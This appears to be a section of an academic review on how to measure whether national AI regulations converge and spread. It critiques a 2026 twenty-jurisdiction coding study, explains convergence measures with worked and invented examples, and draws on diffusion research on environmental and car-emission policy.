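The paper contains two inconsistencies that double coding could expose. In one, the abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the body counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to them. Readers of the act dispute the legal force of the certification that Article 30 covers.

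The other inconsistency is that a summary table lists Taiwan as having evaluation provisions, while the text names it among four jurisdictions that have none. The number of jurisdictions active in at least three areas is also sixteen in the abstract but fifteen in the conclusion. Either Taiwan or Germany, which reaches three areas only through EU law, could explain the difference.

### Many provisions, few binding duties

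Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in all four areas, if EU law is counted for France and Germany. But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law that is in force, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) have more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions, though this count seems to leave out two in Dubai's financial free zone.

The number of provisions a country has is a poor guide to what companies must do. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, of which 12 are binding. Those 12 are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime, and none puts a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Japan has 25 provisions, none of them binding. Peru has few provisions, but they include a binding criminal statute.

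Each area also has its own gaps. Only six of the 136 evaluation provisions are in binding law. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Overall, 56 per cent of the prohibitions specify no method for detecting breaches, and among absolute bans the figure is 27 of 39. Many of these are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints or ordinary policing. Only three reporting provisions give both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two come from EU law, and the third covers AI in Brazil's courts.

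Schwab and colleagues treat the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil as having substantive coverage because each has more than one provision in every area. This threshold measures how much text a jurisdiction has written, since the team usually made one record for each section of a document. A government can therefore fail because it wrote a duty in one section instead of two. Japan passes with no binding law. South Korea fails because it has only one reporting provision, although it is the only jurisdiction outside the EU whose binding rules run from a definition to a computing threshold and then to assessment duties. Three of Brazil's four reporting provisions are in a bill that has been before its legislature since 2023.

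The 22 per cent figure may also understate how much compulsion companies face, because it depends on legal form. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order. The UAE central bank's AI guidance is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. The researchers learned this from experts and could not have found it in the texts alone. A policy's binding force can therefore be coded accurately and still give a misleading picture of how companies behave.

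### Four measures of convergence

Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". But political scientists such as Knill (2005) use "convergence" to mean a change over time. Researchers also have to decide which part of a policy to compare. Holzinger (2006) notes in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* that policies can become more alike in their content, in the way governments make them or in their outcomes, and any of these can change without the others.

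Four common measures capture different kinds of convergence. In the formulas below, x(i,t) is the score, such as a strictness rating, of country i in year t, and N is the number of countries.

*Sigma-convergence* means that the scores become less spread out. Their standard deviation falls between two years:

σ(t) = √( Σ (x(i,t) − mean(t))² / N )

*Beta-convergence* means that countries with low scores catch up. Researchers regress each country's change on its starting score:

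x(i,2) − x(i,1) = α + β × x(i,1) + error

A negative β means that low scorers gained more, or lost less, than high scorers.

*Delta-convergence* means that countries move towards a particular model, such as the EU AI Act. If the model's score is m, the average distance from it falls:

D(t) = Σ |x(i,t) − m| / N

The *pair measure* is the share of country pairs that have the same policy:

S(t) = number of matching pairs / (N × (N − 1) / 2)

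Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, used country pairs to study environmental rules.

In an invented example, four countries have strictness scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the first year and 3, 3, 4 and 4 five years later. The model law has a score of 10.

| Measure | First year | Five years later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (sigma) | 2.24 | 0.50 | Convergence |
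| Average distance from the model (delta) | 5.0 | 6.5 | Movement away from the model |
| Share of pairs with the same score | 0% | 33% | Convergence |

β is −0.8, which also indicates convergence. The four countries have become much more alike while moving away from the model, as could happen if the strictest governments loosened their rules to compete with the others. A researcher who reported only the standard deviation could mistake this for the spread of the model law.

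Coding errors alone can create beta-convergence. If coders mistakenly score a country too low in the first year, its score will usually rise when they read its laws again. If no country changes its policy and random error accounts for a quarter of the variation in first-year scores, the expected β is still −0.25.

For delta-convergence, the model can also change. If m represents the EU duties in force at the end of 2026, the postponement of the high-risk rules lowered m, so countries without such duties came closer to the EU without changing their own rules.

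### Two ways to get 66 per cent

The twenty jurisdictions make 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). The pair measure can hide a large difference, for example in systemic risk assessment. According to Schwab and colleagues, sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on it, but only the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia have a binding one.

| | Any provision | Binding provision |
|---|---|---|
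| Jurisdictions that have one | 16 | 4 |
| Pairs in which both have one | 120 | 6 |
| Pairs in which neither has one | 6 | 120 |
| Pairs in which only one has one | 64 | 64 |
| Share of pairs alike | 66% | 66% |
| Share alike, without pairs in which neither has one | 65% | 9% |

In both columns, 126 of 190 pairs match, but most matching pairs in the first column share a provision, while most in the second share the lack of one. South Africa and Switzerland match on binding risk assessment because neither requires it, and the EU and South Korea match because both do.

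The last row uses the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of pairs that share a provision by the number in which at least one side has it. This is 120 / 184 in the first column and 6 / 70 in the second. The index shows that provisions on risk assessment are common and binding ones are rare. It suits a study of how far a duty has spread because it leaves out pairs in which neither country has the provision.

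Leaving out duties that both countries lack can also mislead, because two governments that considered a duty and rejected it have similar policies. A code for confirmed absence shows that a search found no duty but not why, so it cannot distinguish rejection from neglect. A country may also lack rules because it relies on another jurisdiction's. The expert review attributed Switzerland's lack of rules to reliance on the EU AI Act, which applies to Swiss companies that sell into the EU.

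The counts also treat EU law inconsistently. The sixteen jurisdictions probably include Germany, whose only risk assessment provision comes from the EU AI Act. The four counted as having binding law exclude Germany and France, although the same Act binds companies in both. Including them raises the number with binding law from four to six and lowers the share of matching pairs from 66 to 56 per cent.

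Similarity falls in this case because the first countries to adopt a new duty differ from those that haven't. When no country has the duty, every pair matches. The share of matching pairs then falls until about half the countries have adopted it, and rises again as the rest follow.

| Jurisdictions with the duty, out of 20 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs alike | 100% | 66% | 47% | 66% | 100% |

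A single figure of 66 per cent therefore cannot show whether similarity is rising or falling. The binding documents on systemic risk assessment that Schwab and colleagues found date from 2024 to 2026. If there were none earlier, similarity has fallen from 100 per cent to 66 per cent since 2023, while the duty spread from none to four of the twenty jurisdictions. A sigma measure would also show divergence, because the variance of a yes/no code rises until half the countries have the duty.

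Reconstructing earlier years from the documents' publication dates would undercount past rules, because the dataset leaves out documents that had expired, been withdrawn or been fully replaced by July 2026. For example, a guideline that applied in 2023 and was replaced in 2025 would be missing. Schwab and colleagues recommend repeating the study after twelve months. A repeat would measure change only if it used the same codebook.

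### Categories drawn from EU law

Schwab and colleagues based their definition of general-purpose AI and their four areas on the EU AI Act, the OECD's work and the G7's Hiroshima Process, a 2023 agreement on advanced AI. They found that only the EU had binding law on AI in general in all four areas, and that only the EU's definitions covered all six features of their definition. They acknowledge that the EU looks complete partly because of where the categories came from.

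This effect can be strong. Suppose the EU and another country each impose ten duties on AI companies and have four in common.

| Codebook | Categories | EU covers | Other country covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from EU law | 10 | 100% | 40% |
| Built from the other country's law | 10 | 40% | 100% |
| Built from both laws | 16 | 63% | 63% |

The first codebook has no category for six of the other country's duties, so coders record only the duties it shares with the EU. This makes the country's rules look like an incomplete copy of the EU's. Anyone who used these data to look for a Brussels effect would find one, even if the country's drafters had never read the EU's rules.

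The four areas may have affected the results in this way. They include no separate category for labelling AI-generated content, which is compulsory in South Korea. Adding one would probably give South Korea more binding provisions and a more complete record. But the bias does not determine every result. Of the four provisions on testing whether people can control or stop an AI system, three are from New South Wales, Australia, and one is from India. Ten of the 24 bans on AI capabilities are from the UAE. Most provisions outside the EU are non-binding, and that finding does not depend on the EU coming first.

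To reduce the bias, the team set the threshold for systemic risk lower than the EU's and accepted documents that defined only a subtype of general-purpose AI. But many definitions of generative AI describe what a system produces, such as text or images, so including these documents could have caused the finding that rules focus on outputs and uses instead of models.

Schwab and colleagues tested this by removing the twelve documents that qualified only through such a definition. These contained 12 per cent of the provisions. The main pattern held. The remaining documents focused somewhat more on models, because those removed were mostly non-binding and concerned the use of generative tools. This is good evidence that the wider scope rule did not create the pattern.

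The check does not test for the EU bias, because the team measured the remaining 89 documents with the same four areas and definition. Researchers could test for it directly by building a second codebook from the texts of other jurisdictions, such as Brazil, Japan, Kenya and South Korea, and using it to recode all twenty. If the EU still ranked as most complete, the finding would be much stronger. Dropping the EU from the sample would be easier but not enough, because the categories would still favour countries with EU-like laws.

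### Eleven rulebooks and 74 requirements

*The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), an older comparison for Digital Policy Alert, used much finer categories. It covered eleven AI "rulebooks" from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. Giardini and Fritz tagged the texts paragraph by paragraph with a taxonomy of 74 requirements, such as content watermarking or incident notification, and matched each requirement to one of the five OECD AI Principles. The taxonomy is meant to give one label to elements that they call similar but that different legal traditions name differently.

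The seven jurisdictions' requirements overlapped little in detail. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, report that the requirements appeared 744 times in total. Only data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation appeared in all seven. More than a third of the requirements appeared in only one or two jurisdictions.

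The pair measure would still make jurisdictions look similar on these rare requirements. Seven jurisdictions make 21 pairs. If only one has a requirement, the other six all lack it, so 15 pairs, or 71 per cent, count as alike. The Jaccard index is zero because no pair shares the requirement. Averaged over many rare duties, the pair measure could make very different laws appear to have converged.

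Giardini and Fritz describe divergence at three levels. Governments give different weight to the OECD's principles, use different requirements to pursue the same principle, and write the same requirement differently. Fritz and Giardini illustrate this with China and the EU:

- *Priorities.* China devotes over 30 per cent of its requirements to fairness, compared with 15 per cent in the EU, which devotes over 40 per cent to accountability.
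- *Requirements.* Both use non-discrimination and data protection rules to pursue fairness. China adds content moderation, and the EU adds human oversight.
- *Details.* China's non-discrimination rules require providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content and providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU bans social scoring and requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against bias in training data.

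With this broader taxonomy, China and the EU each have a duty that the other lacks. Much of this difference would disappear under Schwab and colleagues' four areas, which have no separate category for content moderation or human oversight. The broader taxonomy can record duties that have no EU equivalent, though some bias remains because its five headings come from the OECD.

Fritz and Giardini (2024) make clear in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* that the percentages are shares of each jurisdiction's own requirements, so they measure emphasis. If the EU's text had 200 tagged requirements, 15 per cent of them on fairness, and China's had 60, 30 per cent of them on fairness, the EU would have 30 fairness requirements and China would have 18. A law can therefore have a low share for fairness because it contains many other duties.

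Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024) note in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* that the rulebooks also differ in legal nature and in how far they have moved towards adoption. The Chinese texts are three binding regulations, the American ones are an executive order, a non-binding blueprint for an AI bill of rights and a voluntary risk management framework, and others were still bills. The same code can therefore cover a duty in one country and advice in another. Some of the texts are also out of date, since President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 and South Korea has replaced its proposals with the AI Basic Act.

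How much similarity a study finds depends on how broad its categories are. Schwab and colleagues found that 11 of 20 jurisdictions cover all four of the areas they compared, while only three of Digital Policy Alert's 74 requirements appear in all seven of its jurisdictions. Much of this difference would remain even if both studies had used the same texts, because jurisdictions match on a broad category whenever they match on any duty within it. Global Trade Alert, which published parts of the Digital Policy Alert analysis, separates duties to disclose information from users' rights to request it. A single transparency category would treat them as the same.

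Even 74 categories can be too few for a company that has to comply. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and South Korea use a computing threshold to identify the most powerful models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, although the provider can contest this. South Korea sets the threshold at 10^26 and adds two conditions about how advanced and how risky the model is. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside South Korea's class. A single yes/no code for "computing threshold" would not capture this difference.

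Fritz and Giardini also write that divergence is rising at every level of detail. Their comparison covers the rulebooks at one point in time, so it can show that the rules differ but not that the differences are growing. Setting the 2024 comparison beside the 2026 one would not measure a trend either, because the samples and categories differ. Brazil, Canada, the EU and South Korea appear in both comparisons. Coding their current texts with the 74 requirements from 2024 would show whether, for instance, South Korea's final statute is closer to the EU AI Act than its earlier proposals were.

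## Statistical studies of how environmental policies spread

Researchers have measured convergence in environmental policy directly by recording the same policies in the same countries at several dates. They have also used such data to estimate why policies spread, and their methods would work for AI laws if the data were good enough.

### Forty policies over thirty years

Holzinger and colleagues followed 40 environmental policies in 24 countries (21 in Europe, plus the United States, Mexico and Japan). Experts on each country's environmental policy completed a questionnaire, and the researchers checked the answers against existing databases. The data describe these policies in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000.

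The data record whether each country had each of the 40 policies, such as a limit on lead in petrol. For 28 of the policies, they also record the type of policy instrument, and for 21 the exact setting, such as how many grams of carbon monoxide a new car may emit per kilometre. This gives 89 items per country.

A fixed list avoids several problems that trackers have. Every expert answered the same questions, so a blank for 1970 means the expert knew of no such policy, not that nobody had looked. New subjects cannot raise the total, because the list never grows. Limits in grams per kilometre are also comparable between 1970 and 2000, so a lower limit is a stricter one. The list does favour policies that spread widely. By 2000, 26 of the 40 had each been adopted by at least three quarters of the countries. Policies that a few governments tried and the rest ignored are probably missing, which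 would make wide adoption look more common than it is.

The average policy was in place in 11 per cent of the countries in 1970, 26 per cent in 1980, 46 per cent in 1990 and 78 per cent in 2000. Holzinger and colleagues then compared all 276 pairs of countries. They counted two countries that both lacked a policy as dissimilar, so a shared absence could not raise the score. Average similarity rose from 4 per cent in 1970 to 56 per cent in 2000. It was 65 per cent for having a policy and 61 per cent for the type of instrument, but only 33 per cent for the exact setting.

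Even with data this good, the choice of measure affected the results. For limits on carbon monoxide from cars, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose from 0.30 in 1980 to 1.03 in 1990, which indicates divergence, then fell to 0.27 in 2000. But charts of the individual limits showed most countries moving closer together throughout. A few countries with extreme values caused the apparent divergence.

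### Treaties, meetings and trade

To explain the convergence, Holzinger and colleagues estimated how much each pair's similarity changed in each decade, which gave 828 observations. They tested three international causes:

- *Harmonisation*, in which international law obliges governments to adopt a policy. They measured it by joint EU membership and by a score for joining 34 other international bodies, weighted by how strongly each can bind its members.
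- *Transnational communication*, in which officials exchange ideas without any obligation. They measured it by shared membership of 35 bodies, weighted by how much contact each involves and how long the countries had belonged.
- *Regulatory competition*, measured by trade between the two countries and by an index of how open their economies are.

The model also included domestic conditions such as income, energy use and the strength of green parties. The table shows the full model's coefficients as percentage points of extra convergence per decade. For every cause except EU membership, it compares pairs one standard deviation apart.

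| Cause | Extra convergence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries in the EU | 3.0 | −0.1 to 6.2 |
| Joining binding international bodies | 4.0 | 3.2 to 4.8 |
| Contact through international bodies | 3.6 | 0.9 to 6.2 |
| Trade between the two countries | 1.1 | −0.8 to 2.9 |
| Economic openness | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 |

Holzinger and colleagues concluded that harmonisation and communication drove the convergence and that regulatory competition did not seem to play a role. The evidence against competition is weaker than that wording suggests, because the interval for trade includes both zero and an effect of almost 3 points, close to the estimate for communication.

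The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The 276 pairs come from only 24 countries, and each country belongs to 23 pairs. If Hungary adopts a new limit, 23 scores can change, although only one government has made a decision. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledged that the pairs were not independent but expected any bias to be limited.

Results for different kinds of policy raise doubts about what the scores measure. If the score for joining binding bodies captures legal obligation, it should predict convergence mainly on policies with a binding international standard. But its coefficient was 0.535 for those policies and 0.484 for policies without one, so the score may also reflect another trait of countries that join many treaties, such as a general readiness to regulate. The effect of contact through international bodies should be clearest where no binding standard exists, but there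 it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that binding EU policies attract wider attention and spread to countries outside the EU. The contact score may also pick up some of the effect of the obligations.

In these data, governments sometimes borrowed policies from each other without being obliged to. No international rule set limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water, yet national limits became stricter and more alike, and Hungary copied Germany's. Across all the policies, contact between governments was associated with their becoming more alike in whether they had a policy, but not in its exact setting. If AI policy works the same way, meetings at the OECD could lead many governments to adopt transparency rules that differ widely in what they require.

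Holzinger and colleagues warned against generalising from environmental policy, which began almost from nothing in the 1970s. They also noted that governments may have agreed common standards because they feared a race to the bottom, in which case some of the effect attributed to harmonisation in the model would be due to competition. Governments could still compete by enforcing their laws weakly, which would not show up in data on the laws alone.

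### A model of when a country adopts

The 2008 study measured changes over whole decades, so it could not use the order in which countries acted within a decade. An *adoption-timing model*, which political scientists call event history analysis, estimates the probability that a country adopts a policy in a given year. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, trace its use in this field to a 1990 study by Berry and Berry. That study found that American states were more likely to start a lottery if neighbouring states had one, if their own finances were poor, and at certain points in the election cycle.

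A common version of the model is:

log( p(i,t) / (1 − p(i,t)) ) = α(t) + β × x(i,t−1) + ρ × S(i,t−1)

S(i,t−1) = Σ w(i,j) × y(j,t−1)

- p(i,t) is the probability that country i adopts the policy in year t, if it has not done so already. The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds.
- α(t) is a *year effect*, which captures anything that makes adoption more or less likely in all countries that year.
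- x(i,t−1) is a trait of the country in the previous year, such as income, and β is its effect. A real model has several traits, each with its own β.
- y(j,t−1) is 1 if foreign country j had the policy by the previous year and 0 if not.
- w(i,j) is the weight of country j for country i. The weights for each country usually add up to 1.
- S(i,t−1) is therefore the weighted share of foreign countries that already have the policy, and ρ measures how much that share matters.

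A country leaves the data after it adopts a policy, because it can no longer adopt that policy for the first time. Countries that have not adopted the policy by the final year stay in the data to the end and count as not having adopted it yet.

The choice of weights depends on the theory of who influences whom. Export shares suit a theory about market access, geographic closeness suits one about neighbours, and shared memberships suit one about contact between officials.

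| Weights based on | A | B | C | S when only A has adopted | S when A and C have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Closeness | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Shared memberships | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose ρ is 1.8 and the country has a 2 per cent chance of adopting each year when no other country has the policy. If only A has adopted, that chance rises to 5.7 per cent with export weights, 3.4 per cent with membership weights and 2.4 per cent with closeness weights. Over ten years, the chance of adoption is 18 per cent at the 2 per cent yearly rate and 44 per cent at the 5.7 per cent rate.

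The three theories make different predictions while only A has the policy. After C adopts, the values of S are almost the same, so the data are of little use for distinguishing between the theories. The early adoptions are the most informative, but as the earlier sections showed, coding errors also damage the record most at that stage.

### Car emission standards

Car emission standards provide the closest test of whether a large, strict market leads other governments to adopt its rules. Companies that already make cleaner cars for export want the same standard at home, because otherwise local rivals can sell cheaper, dirtier cars. Political scientists call this pattern the California effect, because other American states followed California's strict limits. A *de facto* Brussels effect could become a *de jure* one in the same way.

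Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, describes how strict car emission standards began to spread. In 1970 the United States decided to cut emissions from new cars by 90 per cent. Japan, a large exporter, tightened its own rules soon afterwards. Germany and the United Kingdom, which also exported many cars, proposed the American standards for Europe, but France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed them. By 2000, 46 countries had standards strict enough to require catalytic converters, and by 2009, 67 did, including 36 developing countries.

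Saikawa modelled when 129 countries adopted car emission standards between 1980 and 2000. The main variable was the share of a country's car exports that went to countries with such standards. Its coefficient was 1.79, so a country that sent half its car exports to these markets had about 2.4 times the odds of adopting in a given year as one that sent none (95 per cent interval for this ratio: about 1.2 to 4.9). The effect also held for rich and developing countries separately, though with less certainty.

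Saikawa also tested for pressure from rival exporters, using an index of the strength of a country's position in foreign car markets. Countries with a weaker position were more likely to adopt, as expected if they used cleaner technology to compete. But a country that exported no cars, and so faced no such pressure, would also have an index of zero, which makes this result harder to interpret.

In interviews in China, company managers, researchers and officials told Saikawa that firms with the cleaner technology had lobbied the government to adopt the European standards. China adopted them in 2000, despite strong opposition from domestic firms. Besides responding to export pressure, the government wanted cleaner air and a stronger car industry.

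Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, measured how strict countries' vehicle emission standards were, not only whether they had them. They scored up to 147 developing countries from 0 to 4, where 1 is equivalent to the EU's Euro 1 standard and 4 to Euro 4. For each country, they multiplied the value of its vehicle and parts exports to each foreign market by the strictness of that market's standards, and added up the results. Because they used the value of exports instead of shares, a country that sold billions of dollars' worth of cars to the EU had a higher total than one that sold a few thousand cars there and none elsewhere.

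Countries with higher export scores in 2003–2007 had stricter standards in 2008. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 90 per cent higher odds of being at a stricter level. Foreign investment in the car industry was also associated with stricter standards, but not after Perkins and Neumayer controlled for general openness to trade and investment.

Their stronger test followed countries from 1993 to 2008 and included a separate effect for each country and each year. These effects remove lasting differences between countries, such as Chile always being stricter than a poorer neighbour, and changes common to all countries, such as cheaper catalytic converters. The test then measures whether a country tightened its standards after its export markets had done so, compared with countries less exposed to those markets. The export effect was positive in every version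 of this test, while the effect of foreign investment was never distinguishable from zero. Perkins and Neumayer caution that the investment data had many gaps.

These results are consistent with the 2008 study's weak result for trade. Holzinger and colleagues measured total trade between two countries, including goods unrelated to the policies. Their model also tested whether trading partners' policies become more alike, but two countries that trade very little with each other could both adopt American standards because they export to the United States. Exports from the regulated industry to the strict market are the better measure for testing a market-driven Brussels effect.

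Cars are also an especially favourable case for a market-driven Brussels effect, because a government can keep a car that fails an emissions test out of its market and a factory saves money by making one version. Perkins and Neumayer say their findings do not extend to rules about how companies make things. Many of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, such as risk management and record-keeping, concern a company's procedures as well as its product. A software company may also be able to switch off a feature in one country more cheaply than a car maker can run a second production line. The car studies make a market-driven Brussels effect for AI plausible, but they do not estimate its size.

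### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared customs across hundreds of societies, counting each society as a separate case. Francis Galton objected that some of them might have taken their customs from a common source, so they were not independent cases. Political scientists still call this Galton's problem, and Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking ‘Galton’s Problem’ Seriously*, treated it as a reason to develop a proper theory of how governments' choices depend on one another.

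Researchers who ignore diffusion credit domestic causes with policies that one government copied from another. They also see diffusion where there was none if they ignore governments' exposure to the same influences.

In the 2008 data, no country in the sample had a policy on carbon dioxide from heavy industry in 1980, but 12.5 per cent had one by 1990 and 71 per cent by 2000. Governments may have copied one another, but they had also signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and read the same scientific assessments. The adoption rates alone are consistent with either explanation.

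Year effects remove a shock only if it affects all countries equally. In an invented example, 50 countries have large digital economies and 50 do not, and each group trades only within itself. A new technology then gives each country with a large digital economy a 20 per cent chance each year of adopting a law, and each of the others a 4 per cent chance. No government pays attention to what another does.

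| | Digital economies | Other economies |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters in the first year | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Trading partners with the law at the start of the second year | 20% | 4% |
| Adopters in the second year | 8 of 40 | 2 of 48 |

Countries whose partners had already adopted were much more likely to adopt in the second year. A model fitted to that year would estimate ρ at about 11, so a rise of ten percentage points in partners' adoption would appear to triple a country's odds of adopting, although the true effect is zero. Adding a year effect would not fix this, because the false result comes from comparing countries within the same year. The researcher would have to measure how exposed each country was to the technology and include that in the model.

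Country effects remove lasting differences between the groups, but they rarely work in an adoption-timing model because a country that never adopts shows no change over time, and one that adopts leaves the data immediately. Perkins and Neumayer could use country effects because a government can move through several levels of strictness. A yes/no code for "has an AI law" does not record those levels.

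### False emulation in country pairs

Researchers also fit adoption-timing models to ordered pairs of countries, in which the first country might copy the second. They count it as emulation when the first country adopts a policy that the second already has. This lets them test whether governments copy countries with particular traits, such as wealth.

Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, identified an ambiguity in this method. If many governments are moving towards the same policy for their own reasons, later adopters will seem to copy earlier ones. Boehmke corrected the model, re-examined American states' policies on pain treatment, and reached different conclusions.

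Suppose 40 of 50 rich countries and 10 of 50 poor countries already have a law. Each country without it has a 20 per cent chance of adopting it this year, whatever the others have done. When one of these countries is paired with a rich country, there is about an 80 per cent chance that the rich country already has the law, so the researcher records emulation in about 16 per cent of these pairs (0.20 × 0.80). For pairs with a poor country, the figure is about 4 per cent (0.20 × 0.20). Governments therefore seem four times as likely to copy rich countries as poor ones, even though each government decides independently.

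The solution is to leave out pairs in which neither country has adopted the policy, because the follower has nothing to copy. The rate is then 20 per cent for both rich and poor countries, and the false preference disappears. But the correction does not show that the remaining adoptions are copies. All of them are independent decisions, and the data would still record each one as emulation.

The same error is easy to make with AI laws. The EU was among the first to adopt a comprehensive statute, so almost any later law moves its country closer to the EU. An analyst who compared how often countries moved towards the EU and towards India, which has no such statute, would conclude that the EU was more influential. The comparison would be fairer if it included only jurisdictions with laws that others could copy, such as South Korea.

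### One indicator for several mechanisms

Even a reliable estimate of ρ would not explain why the foreign adoptions mattered. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, reviewed 114 studies and found that researchers used different indicators for the same mechanism and the same indicator for different mechanisms. The environmental studies and the research on American states provide examples.

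| Indicator | Mechanism in some work | Mechanism or cause it could also represent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared membership of international bodies | Learning, in Saikawa's model | Emulation and shared expertise, which Holzinger and colleagues group with learning |
| Number of countries that already have the policy | Emulation, in Saikawa's model | Learning from more evidence, or a worldwide trend |
| Adoption by neighbouring states | Learning | Competition |

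Saikawa's count of earlier adopters is especially hard to interpret because it is the same for every country in a given year and rises over time along with public concern about pollution and the supply of suitable technology. The model's separate effects for five-year periods remove only part of such a trend.

Exports to the EU would be an obvious weight in a study of AI rules, but a positive ρ would be consistent with all four mechanisms, so it would not show why a country like Vietnam passed its law.

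Researchers can better distinguish the mechanisms by testing predictions that differ between them. If rules spread through learning, governments should become less likely to adopt a rule after evidence that it has failed. Competition should have the most effect in countries whose AI companies sell abroad, and coercion should lead to adoptions around the dates of trade agreements. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems could provide a test of learning.

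### How much a few adoptions can support

In an adoption-timing model, the amount of information depends mainly on the number of adoptions, not the number of country-years. Ten more years in which no government acts would add little information about what prompts adoption. Statisticians often use a rule of thumb of ten events for each predictor, though some accept five. By these standards, a dozen adoptions support one predictor, or two at most. Saikawa's model could include at most 44 adoptions and had nine predictors besides the period effects, so even the car study had fewer than five adoptions per predictor.

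A dozen adoptions provide little evidence about what makes a policy spread. Suppose half of all countries trade heavily with the EU, and 12 countries adopt an AI law. If trade makes no difference, each adoption is equally likely to come from either half. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would happen by chance about 15 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 10 to 2 about 4 per cent. A researcher using the usual 5 per cent threshold therefore needs at least 10 of the 12 adoptions to come from the same half to conclude that trade matters, before controlling for other factors such as income.

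If trade with the EU really tripled a country's chance of adopting, the researcher would have only about a 39 per cent chance of seeing such a split. When the split did appear, the estimated ratio would be at least five to one, so the published effect would be too large.

Of the eight general AI statutes described in the first section, only the ones from South Korea, Japan, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Taiwan are useful for this test. The EU's is the supposed source, Italy's accompanies an EU regulation that already binds Italy, and Peru's came before the EU's. Even if all five remaining countries belonged to the half that trade most with the EU, the chance of a split this uneven without any influence would be 2 in 32, or about 6 per cent, so no pattern among these five laws could pass the usual 5 per cent threshold in this test.

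Mallinson and Jansa examined how early results change as more governments adopt a policy. For 83 policies, each eventually adopted by at least 42 American states, they fitted a model after the first few adoptions and refitted it each time more states adopted. The estimated effect of neighbouring states changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted. Statistical significance was even less stable. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes in court, the effect of neighbours was significant at some points and not at others, even after more than 30 states had adopted.

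Mallinson and Jansa also cite a reversal in Mallinson's own research. A 2018 study with Hannah found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but that pathway disappeared when Mallinson and Hannah added later adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa interpret such changes as partly real, because early and later adopters may act for different reasons. An early model of AI laws might therefore describe the first adopters correctly but forecast the next thirty poorly.

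### ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months governments on every continent were discussing generative AI. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's final rules on general-purpose models were negotiated in 2023. It became law in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

A yearly panel can barely separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of the Act becoming law. Neither had happened from 2016 to 2021, only ChatGPT had been released in 2023, and both had happened from 2024 onwards. One year is too short to measure how governments respond to the technology alone, especially as a statute can take several years to draft. Year effects would absorb the average response to both events, so the researcher would have to rely on differences between countries. But the countries most exposed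 to ChatGPT probably also include many with close ties to the EU, as in the invented example of the digital economies.

Data on individual provisions could help avoid this problem. ChatGPT gave governments a reason to regulate AI but no particular reason to choose the EU's rules, such as a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, over others. A researcher could divide provisions into those in the EU Act and those that appear only in other countries' laws, then compare how fast each type spreads. The table gives invented figures for the rise in the average share of countries with a provision.

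| | Provisions in the EU Act | Other provisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's main trading partners | 20 points | 14 points | 6 points |
| Other countries | 8 points | 7 points | 1 point |

Adoption of EU provisions was 12 points higher among the trading partners than in other countries. But the trading partners also adopted more provisions that the EU does not have, which suggests that they were legislating more in general. In the other countries, EU provisions were adopted slightly more often than non-EU provisions (by 1 point), perhaps because they were easier to write. Subtracting this from the 6-point gap among the trading partners leaves an effect of 5 points.

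This comparison removes the effect of a shock that makes some countries legislate more on everything, but it can still mislead because trading partners with legal systems similar to the EU's might have preferred the same provisions without any EU influence. The test also requires a codebook with enough provisions from outside the EU.

### Models of AI laws in American states

The United States offers more adopters to study than the international record. Its 50 states have similar constitutions and separate legislatures, and they now pass many AI-related laws each year. Political scientists have begun to model this lawmaking. Mallinson and Jansa cite two 2024 studies of this emerging issue. Parinandi and colleagues studied the politics and content of state AI legislation, and Robles and Mallinson studied how autonomous vehicle policies spread between states.

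Mallinson and Jansa support studying AI policy at every stage of its spread, but they warn against drawing general conclusions about diffusion from a single policy that is still spreading. State AI laws also cover many subjects. A budget act, a deepfake ban and a hiring rule are separate policies, so each type has far fewer adoptions than the total. A narrowly defined type of state law could still exceed 20 adoptions well before general national statutes do.

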